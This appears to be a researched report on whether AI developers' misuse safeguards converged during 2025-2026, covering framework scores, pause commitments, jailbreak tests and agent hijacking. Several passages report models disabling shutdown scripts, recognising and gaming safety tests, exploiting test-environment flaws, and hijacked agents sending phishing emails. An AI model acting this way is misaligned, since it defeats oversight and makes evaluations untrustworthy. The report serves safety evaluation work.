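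An outside test from September 2026 is better evidence. LatchBio, a biology company that evaluates AI models, gave models routine research tasks and dangerous ones disguised by, for example, mislabelling files or splitting a virus's genome into fragments. Grok 4.6 had the best combined score for refusing the dangerous tasks and completing the routine ones. SpaceXAI reports that it refused 59.2 per cent of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than from the filters that had been central to xAI's biology defences a year earlier.

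LatchBio also found that this version did much better than the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested before. SpaceXAI had apparently strengthened the model's safeguards after launch, so the launch-day card may understate how well the model later resisted misuse. Even the improved version failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised tasks.

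## Did written safety rules across the industry become more alike?

xAI and DeepSeek both wrote fuller rules during this period, but the leading developers were rewriting theirs as well. Two non-profits graded many companies by a single method. SaferAI scored the safety frameworks themselves, while the Future of Life Institute graded each company's safety work more broadly, in several editions.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

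*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria came from industries with long experience of managing severe risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. A firm promise to do something scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" it.

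| Scores in per cent | Overall | Reducing | Identifying | Analysing | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 41 | 26 | 21 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 35 |
| G42 | 24 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 38 |
| Meta | 21 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Cohere | 8 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
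| Best score on every criterion, combined | 51 | 54 | 47 | 28 | 75 |

Misuse safeguards fall mostly under reducing risks, where xAI had the lowest score of the twelve. It scored the same as Google DeepMind on identifying and analysing risks. xAI's framework therefore described the dangers about as well as a leading developer's, but committed the company to much less in response.

The last row shows the score a company could get by combining the best provisions from all twelve frameworks. Even that combination would score only 28 per cent for analysing risks, the weakest category. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none described how to look for kinds of risk not already on its list. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

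In March 2025, METR had checked the same twelve companies' policies for nine elements and credited both Anthropic and Microsoft with all nine. Stelling and colleagues, using a finer scale, gave Anthropic 34 per cent and Microsoft 18. In a later count, METR credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment and with accountability arrangements, both missing from xAI's first draft. By that measure xAI had moved closer to the leaders, though its score for reducing risks suggests that the new text had little substance.

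The study discloses a possible conflict of interest, as SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study also scored companies as if they would keep their promises, so a company could get credit for a rule it later ignored. It gives only one set of scores, so it can't show a trend. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Three editions of the Safety Index

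The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, so the index can show change over time. Its scores use the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
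| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The three leading developers averaged 2.17 in July 2025, and the three lagging developers graded in every edition (xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek) averaged 0.74. This gap of 1.43 points narrowed to 1.25 in December, then widened to 1.65 in mid-2026, so by this measure the lagging developers were further behind than a year earlier.

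However, the overall score covers more than written rules or misuse. Reviewers receive a file of evidence on each company and grade the company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each area, then averages the six results, so safety frameworks make up a sixth of the total. A company that raised its framework grade from F to C would gain only a third of a point overall, and it could lose as much for its treatment of whistleblowers.

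The framework grades alone are flatter. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its successor graded frameworks as follows.

| Safety frameworks only | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

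In points, the leaders averaged about 2.3 both times, while the average for xAI and the three Chinese companies rose from 0.5 to 0.6. Alibaba accounts for the whole increase, although it had still not published a framework. The reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team and signing the Chinese industry commitments.

The reviewers used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, so they could not consider xAI's framework of 30 June, the measures Chinese developers announced that autumn, or DeepSeek's release policy.

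### Why a grade can change when the rules don't

xAI's framework grade fell from D+ to D even though the reviewers had the same document, from August 2025, both times. The evidence file for the 2026 edition did not include the version that xAI had published in December. A third of a grade may therefore reflect nothing more than different reviewers or stricter expectations. Two members of the panel had left and one had joined. Anthropic's rise from C+ to B- was no larger than xAI's fall, so it's weak evidence of a better framework.

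The Future of Life Institute also changed its criteria, using 34 indicators in July 2025, 35 in December and 37 in 2026. The two additions in 2026 concerned companies' responses to serious incidents and the military use of their models. Both are reasonable subjects for a safety index, but a company can do badly on either without making its models easier to use for a biological attack. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so outsiders can't remove the new ones and recalculate a comparable score.

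DeepSeek's results show how much these choices can matter. Its overall score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then fell by more than half, although it had no published framework at any point. In December the reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulations require, including content labels and incident reporting, and noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. Neither observation fully explains the rise and fall in DeepSeek's score.

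Companies can also raise their scores by answering the institute's survey, because a response counts as one of its indicators. Meta, which had not responded in 2025, did so in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which had always responded before, did not and fell from fourth to seventh. The answers also give reviewers evidence for other indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can look worse than it is. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

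The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades partly to put reputational pressure on companies. Companies may respond by improving their safeguards, but publishing a longer document is easier. xAI's July 2026 grade was also a poor guide to how its next models would behave. Two months later, Grok 4.6 had the best combined score in LatchBio's test of disguised biology requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by scoring only what models do. It measures whether they refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, and still answer harmless ones.

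### Meta's rules for open weights

Meta had a published framework by March 2025, unlike the Chinese developers, but it also published the weights of its Llama models, unlike Anthropic. It revised the framework in July 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

The 2026 text sorts models into three levels, "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model is "high" if releasing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance. It is "critical" if releasing it could make such a catastrophe possible in a way that nothing else would, and Meta can't reduce that risk. It is also "critical" if continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to such a catastrophe. For cyberattacks, Meta first gives the model a set of simple challenges. Models that score below the threshold count as "moderate or lower", and the rest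 go on to harder tests.

The framework also addresses the main weakness of open weights, which is that attackers can train a published model further to change its behaviour. When Meta plans to publish a model, its safeguards have to withstand competent attackers who do this. This standard is more realistic than DeepSeek's test without service guardrails.

Meta discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It says only that it will use automated tests, red-teaming and human studies. According to the 2026 Index, reviewers praised the analysis of threats in Meta's framework but called its coverage of these weapons inadequate. They also criticised the framework for narrowing the risks it covers and for giving the board no power over release decisions.

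The two grading projects ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's 2025 framework one point above Google DeepMind's because Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google more often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute scored Google well above Meta in every edition because its grades also cover testing, research and disclosure. Meta's written rules were strong for their time, but the company published less evidence that it was applying them.

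This makes it hard to tell whether Meta's releases followed its rules. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, when its first framework was already in place. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported meaningful tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta may have tested Llama 4 privately, but it had not published enough information for outsiders to confirm that the models had passed. In December, the institute's reviewers urged Meta to provide more substantial model cards and be more cautious about releasing weights. They found more internal and external testing in 2026, but outsiders cannot check a release against Meta's biological threshold because Meta keeps it private.

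### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral, the French developer, also publishes the weights of many of its models. It promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, including thresholds, by February 2025, but still had not done so in June 2026. It had therefore set no thresholds that its releases could violate.

Mistral entered the Index in 2026 in last place, with an F for its framework. Missing documentation was part of the reason, but its models also did poorly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers said its leaders consistently played down frontier risks. Mistral did not answer the survey, and it may have rules that it has shared only with regulators, as the EU's code of practice allows. A private framework could still improve Mistral's decisions, but users and researchers could not hold the company to it.

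Like Mistral, Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework. For at least the rest of 2025, the twelve companies that already had frameworks revised them, but no other major developer published one.

### Stronger defences at the top

The leading developers strengthened their misuse safeguards during 2025, most clearly against biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its security scale, one level above the protections Amodei had described in February. Anthropic added classifiers to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and tightened security around the model's weights. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards.

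Google DeepMind and Anthropic also expanded their written rules. By April 2026 Google DeepMind had added "tracked" capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe, along with early-warning thresholds that a model should reach before the main ones. Anthropic published a second document, its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, with two tiers of danger for each of four risks. For cyber risk, the first tier covers models that give an attacker meaningful assistance, and the second covers models that can carry out complete cyber operations by themselves.

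In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Such a pause costs a company sales, and the lagging developers' rules had not yet led to anything comparable across a whole line of models. The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic will decide when the filters are good enough.

### Weaker promises to stop

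By then Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, but the February 2026 revision committed it only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer for the 2026 Index said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

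Reviewers also said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the companies' voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

The retreat mainly concerned pauses, not the filters and monitoring that make misuse harder. Anthropic's new policy still commits it to maintain or improve its third-level protections against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. But Anthropic promises less for itself than it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that companies make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their models, but it doesn't commit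 to meeting that standard alone.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, was harsher, saying on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the written rules, which give companies more room to release a risky model but don't commit them to releasing one that has failed its tests.

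### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025 when the 2026 Index went to its reviewers, contains the clearest rule about competitors. If another developer's model changes the level of risk that already exists, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards on three conditions:

- the overall risk of severe harm does not increase
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it explains why.

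As with DeepSeek's relative release levels, the argument is that attackers can use the rival's model instead. Stricter safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users and could drive customers away.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 and still meet the third condition. Whether it also met the first would depend on who the attackers were. Someone who compares every available model would already have gone to the rival, so the change might make little difference. But some people use whichever chatbot they already have, and more of them would succeed. OpenAI would have to estimate how many, and that estimate would determine whether its rule allowed the change.

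A second company with the same clause could lower its safeguards too, as long as they remained above 40. The developers would then be more alike, but misuse would be easier. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall collectively. DeepSeek's release levels could lower standards in the same way.

The public acknowledgement is a useful protection because a company would have to admit that it was lowering its safeguards and defend the decision. The clause still makes OpenAI's commitments less predictable, since a competitor's actions can change what they require.

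### Closer in subject, and closer on stopping

The companies' safety documents came to cover mostly the same dangers. The documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all address chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks, and all but OpenAI's and Meta's also treat large-scale manipulation as a main risk. Anthropic's compliance framework and xAI's December 2025 framework both defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's law. OpenAI set a far higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

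The companies' rules about when to hold a model back moved towards each other from both directions.

| Developer | Earlier position | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would pause on its own | Would consider a pause, depending partly on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Had pause commitments | Effectively voided them, according to reviewers |
| Meta | Had a pause commitment | Weakened it, according to reviewers |
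| xAI | No condition for stopping in its first draft | Proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | Won't release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable |

Rules on this point converged partly because leaders weakened theirs. xAI and DeepSeek added conditions they had lacked, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind loosened conditions that had once set them apart. Each company now has wide discretion over whether to stop.

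The quality of the documents converged much less. The gap in framework grades between leading and lagging developers barely narrowed up to June 2026, and Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had still published nothing to grade. xAI's June framework and DeepSeek's policy came too late for the Index. They probably brought the two companies' written rules closer to the leaders', though DeepSeek's policy disappeared from its website within a day.

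## Do independent tests show the gap closing?

Outside testers found that by 2026, models from DeepSeek and Z.ai had clearly improved at refusing requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and refused most of them. But open-weight models still answered many dangerous questions that sounded less suspicious, and attackers could still get past DeepSeek's trained refusals. xAI's models came closer to the leaders', though xAI's results varied between tests and from month to month.

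### DeepSeek in 2025

*Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported in early February that researchers had succeeded every time they tried to jailbreak DeepSeek. This was one of the first widely reported tests.

On 30 September, the US government's standards agency, NIST, published a fuller comparison by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the centre tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When testers added a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

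The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model is processing for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

CAISI had a stake in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about which tests CAISI chose and how it presented them. The jailbreak figure of 94 per cent is still credible, because DeepSeek, which had an interest in reporting a low rate, had just reported 85.9 per cent for R1 without its filter. The two tests used different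 questions, so the difference between the figures means little.

### Better refusals in early 2026

DeepSeek released its next flagship, V4 Pro, in the spring of 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused all of the study's plainly worded harmful requests but almost none once the researchers attacked its safeguards. DeepSeek's models had not become noticeably harder to jailbreak.

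Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, runs a monitoring platform that uses benchmarks and red-teaming to test a wider range of advanced models for misuse and loss-of-control risks. Its report on the first quarter of 2026, which its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced on 29 May, found that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

Regular monitoring is better evidence of a trend than a single test because the tester can use the same procedure on successive models. However, safeguards could improve across developers without narrowing the gap between them.

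By August, Concordia AI was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the May finding, since a model can become more dangerous overall if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards. Concordia AI had also launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

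### Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and its successor

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

To test the cyber safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Testers made each request first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 complied with few requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

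GLM-5.2 did much worse when nobody stated a purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, step by step, and it never refused. A developer might allow this work because security researchers do it legitimately, but an attacker can leave out the reason for asking.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would refuse an attacker less often than the leading American models, but it was also less capable at such work. With their service guardrails off, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7 per cent of the available points on the full version of this test and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent.

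In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. The graders checked whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

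Z.ai had therefore moved ahead of other Chinese developers on several measures but still trailed the leaders. The results can't show how much it had improved since 2025, because CAISI's earlier evaluation covered a different developer and used different tests.

Anthropic judged the next version, GLM-5.3, more harshly. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic found the model's safeguards weak and could easily get harmful content from it. If Anthropic is right about the model's abilities, Z.ai closed a large gap in hacking skill within about three months. Anthropic sells rival models and benefits when customers and governments worry about Chinese ones, but its verdict on the safeguards fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit.

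### One biology test for 52 models

SecureBio, the biosecurity group that had helped xAI write its test questions, published a broader comparison in July 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates.

| Type of prompt | Number | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens | 249 | Refuse all general users |
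| Research that could be misused | 149 | Refuse the public, but help verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to risky topics | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10 per cent of the 398 risky prompts, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

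The best open-weight model answered some of the highest-risk prompts, so a developer could only partly defend a low score by arguing that the middle group of prompts is ordinary science. The model refused at most 199 of the 398 prompts. Even if all those refusals were in the highest-risk group, it still answered at least 50 of that group's 249 prompts. Being more permissive also did not make the open models much more useful, because almost every model in the comparison answered nearly all the harmless questions.

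The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference between these scores and V4 Pro's perfect record on plain requests. Marshall and colleagues varied the tone and directness of their prompts, and some place a dangerous question inside a believable research project. A model that has learned to spot obvious malice can miss these. CAISI found the same pattern in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 refused to help attackers who stated their intent but helped those who didn't.

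SecureBio then began repeating the test, and some scores changed substantially though no new model had been released. While the researchers were writing their paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46 per cent of the risky prompts to refusing 74 per cent. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the comparison between xAI and Anthropic shows how quickly a gap can move.

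| | Early October 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts refused, Grok 4.7 | 88.5% | About 80% |
| Risky prompts refused, Claude Opus 5.5 | About 99% | About 99% |
| Difference | About 10 points | About 19 points |

The gap nearly doubled in a month because Grok 4.7 refused less, though it still refused far more than the best open-weight model had in July. Grok also answered 97 to 99 per cent of the harmless questions, while Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 per cent in late October and 56.7 per cent a week later. Anthropic's near-perfect refusals came with real inconvenience for biologists and students, and xAI may have fallen short partly because it takes a different view of how much inconvenience is acceptable. SecureBio attributes both companies' changes to blocks on the hosted service, not to the models themselves.

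xAI did less well under attack that summer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July, compared four models under identical conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. On this measure xAI was level with one of the three leaders because that leader was weak, which makes for a poor sort of convergence. LatchBio ranked the later Grok 4.6 first in September, but it tested whether models noticed disguised biology tasks, which is a different skill from withstanding jailbreaks.

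### Two tests of DeepSeek in autumn 2026

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the group ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access.

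Most of the evaluations concerned loss of control. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including one involving access to potentially dangerous tools. These improvements are an encouraging sign about DeepSeek's safety work in general, but they are little evidence of whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

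The November evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned bears much more directly on misuse. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no say in the testing methods or the conclusions, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It tested five risk areas, with and without guardrails.

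| Risk area | Findings on V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Has substantial knowledge, but falls short of the strongest model tested on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
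| Harmful manipulation | Is easier to catch manipulating than its predecessor, and avoids harmful persuasion more often, though still less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them |

The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas. This result would put it at the lowest level of the release policy DeepSeek published the following week. Concordia AI also found the model substantially safer than its predecessor.

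The results were less reassuring when Concordia AI attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, which attackers adjust based on the model's responses. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia AI probably measured the falls with the guardrails off. If so, these ranges show that the guardrails protected some areas much better than others. The area that gained 18.2 points had lost around 40 or more, so the guardrails recovered less than half of the loss. In biology they recovered at least 70 per cent of the loss, even assuming biology had the largest fall. DeepSeek's hosted service therefore had a useful defence against attacks in biology, one of the most serious areas, but a much weaker one in the area that gained 18.2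 points.

With guardrails on, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test. This shows that DeepSeek caught up with other lagging developers, such as Z.ai and Moonshot. It doesn't establish how far ahead GPT 5.6 Sol was, which is the gap that matters for convergence with the leaders.

### Why one model gets two answers

DeepSeek's hosted service and a downloaded copy get different scores because the guardrails aren't included with the weights. For example, a hypothetical model within Concordia AI's ranges might score 90 for safety in biology, but under attack score 80 with guardrails and 35 without them. A journalist who tested the website would call the model fairly safe, while a security researcher with a downloaded copy would call it easy to misuse.

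Even 35 would overstate how safe the downloaded copy is, because Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface with its trained refusals in place, and an attacker who has the weights can remove them. CAISI likewise describes its own results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

This also affects how to read CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without added filters, but tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' classifiers switched on. It acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have produced different results. The comparison is a fair measure of what an attacker can get, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 but not GPT-5.5, though it is unfair to Z.ai as a measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

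Leading developers depend on guardrails too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's model, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests under the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version with the full production safeguards also refused every request.

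A weakness like that matters less at OpenAI, since its customers can't switch off the classifiers. If DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes weights with the same weakness, anyone can run the model without classifiers. So a lagging developer can catch up on its hosted service, where it can rely heavily on added filters, and remain far behind on the weights it releases. In its November test, Concordia AI found evidence that both DeepSeek's service and its model had improved, but the model alone still failed under adversarial testing.

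### Why refusing comes easier than resisting

Openly malicious requests resemble one another, so a developer can collect thousands of them, train its model to refuse them and check its progress on public benchmarks. Leading models already refuse nearly all of these requests, so a lagging developer that does this work catches up quickly.

Resistance is a different problem because attackers choose their words. A model's average result can improve a great deal while its worst case barely changes. If a model refuses 99 of 100 possible wordings of a dangerous request, it scores 99 per cent on a test that picks wordings at random, but an attacker who can try all 100 will get the answer. Better training might leave only one wording in a thousand that works, and a patient attacker could still find it and share it.

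Gray Swan, a security company, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that 4,508 people attacked 26 models in its public contest during part of November 2026. Only 2.8 per cent of the 5.7 million attempts worked, but 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke through at least once.

Some tests search harder than others for the worst case. CAISI's testers chose the best of a fixed set of public jailbreaks for each model, so a developer could do well by training against jailbreaks already in circulation. Adaptive attackers also look for new ones. GLM-5.2's good cyber results against public jailbreaks are therefore compatible with Anthropic's low opinion of the safeguards on GLM-5.2's successor, even without assuming that Anthropic's interests biased its opinion.

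The leaders have also raised the standard for resisting jailbreaks. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4 and 5.7 per cent. A company that publishes its models' weights can't match these rates by copying the guardrails on the leaders' services.

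### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Within a few months, these models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80 per cent for recognising tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

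Neo Research published its findings in June 2026, days after Concordia AI reported that misuse safeguards were improving. If models refuse more readily when they suspect a test, some of that improvement would disappear outside tests. Test recognition is also growing fastest among the lagging developers' models, which could make the safeguards gap appear to be closing.

Test recognition is a smaller danger for misuse tests than for loss-of-control tests. Neo Research used fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation, and such stories contain many clues that someone invented them. A single question about a pathogen can read the same whether it comes from a tester or an attacker, so the model has little evidence that it is being tested. Concordia AI found that models often recognized they were being tested on two well-known benchmarks, one on misaligned agents and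 one on resisting shutdown, and advised caution about those results. Fangcun AI gave a similar warning about its tests, most of which were of this kind.

Models' recognition that they are being tested could affect misuse results more as testers turn to long agent tasks, which require invented companies, files and networks. It could also distort capability evaluations if a model deliberately underperforms. Concordia AI checked its logs for models that refused capability tasks or cheated on them. It found that V4 Pro 0813 sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited flaws in the test environment, which could make the model look more capable than it is.

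### Different tests and interested testers

Each of these testers measured something different. CAISI's 94 per cent is the share of openly malicious requests that a model answered under a common jailbreak. SecureBio's "fewer than half" is a refusal rate without any jailbreak, and Concordia AI's 40 to 65 points are a fall in a composite score. The three figures therefore can't be compared to show that DeepSeek or its peers improved from 2025 to 2026. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

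Hosted services are also harder to test, because a company can tighten or relax its filters at any time without changing the model's name. A comparison of Grok 4.7 with Opus 5.5 in early October would have been out of date by November. Downloaded weights stay the same, so testers can repeat old experiments and check each other's work.

None of the main testers is wholly disinterested either. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. Concordia AI has received money from DeepSeek, co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and has also worked with Z.ai, whose model was in the comparison. SecureBio has advised xAI and tests OpenAI's models before release. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese scheme in which companies register their models with the state think tank CAICT, which issues certificates and publicises the results. Companies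 that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so many good certificates would be weak evidence about the industry.

Findings that go against a tester's interest deserve more weight. CAISI reported that a Chinese model withstood public jailbreaks and hijacking attempts. Concordia AI told a paying client that attacks cut the safety scores of the client's model by 40 points or more. These findings make it hard to attribute either the reported improvement in Chinese models or its limits to national bias.

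### Which gaps narrowed

The gap narrowed most clearly on undisguised requests. In tests of less obvious requests and deliberate attacks, the leaders kept a large advantage over open-weight models in 2026, but few tests measured either in the same way at two different dates.

| Measure | Evidence | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly malicious requests | DeepSeek's R1 rarely refused dangerous questions in early 2025. By mid-2026, V4 Pro refused all plain requests in one test and GLM-5.2 refused most in another | Narrowed |
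| Resisting jailbreaks, DeepSeek's model without guardrails | Attackers nearly always succeeded in February 2025, September 2025 and May 2026. The August 2026 version was safer overall but still lost 40 to 65 points | No clear narrowing |
| Refusing less obvious biology requests, open-weight models | The best refused fewer than half in July 2026, and the most cautious closed model refused almost all | Still wide, with no earlier figure |
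| Refusing biology requests, xAI against Anthropic | The difference grew from about 10 to 19 points in October and November 2026 | Widened over one month |
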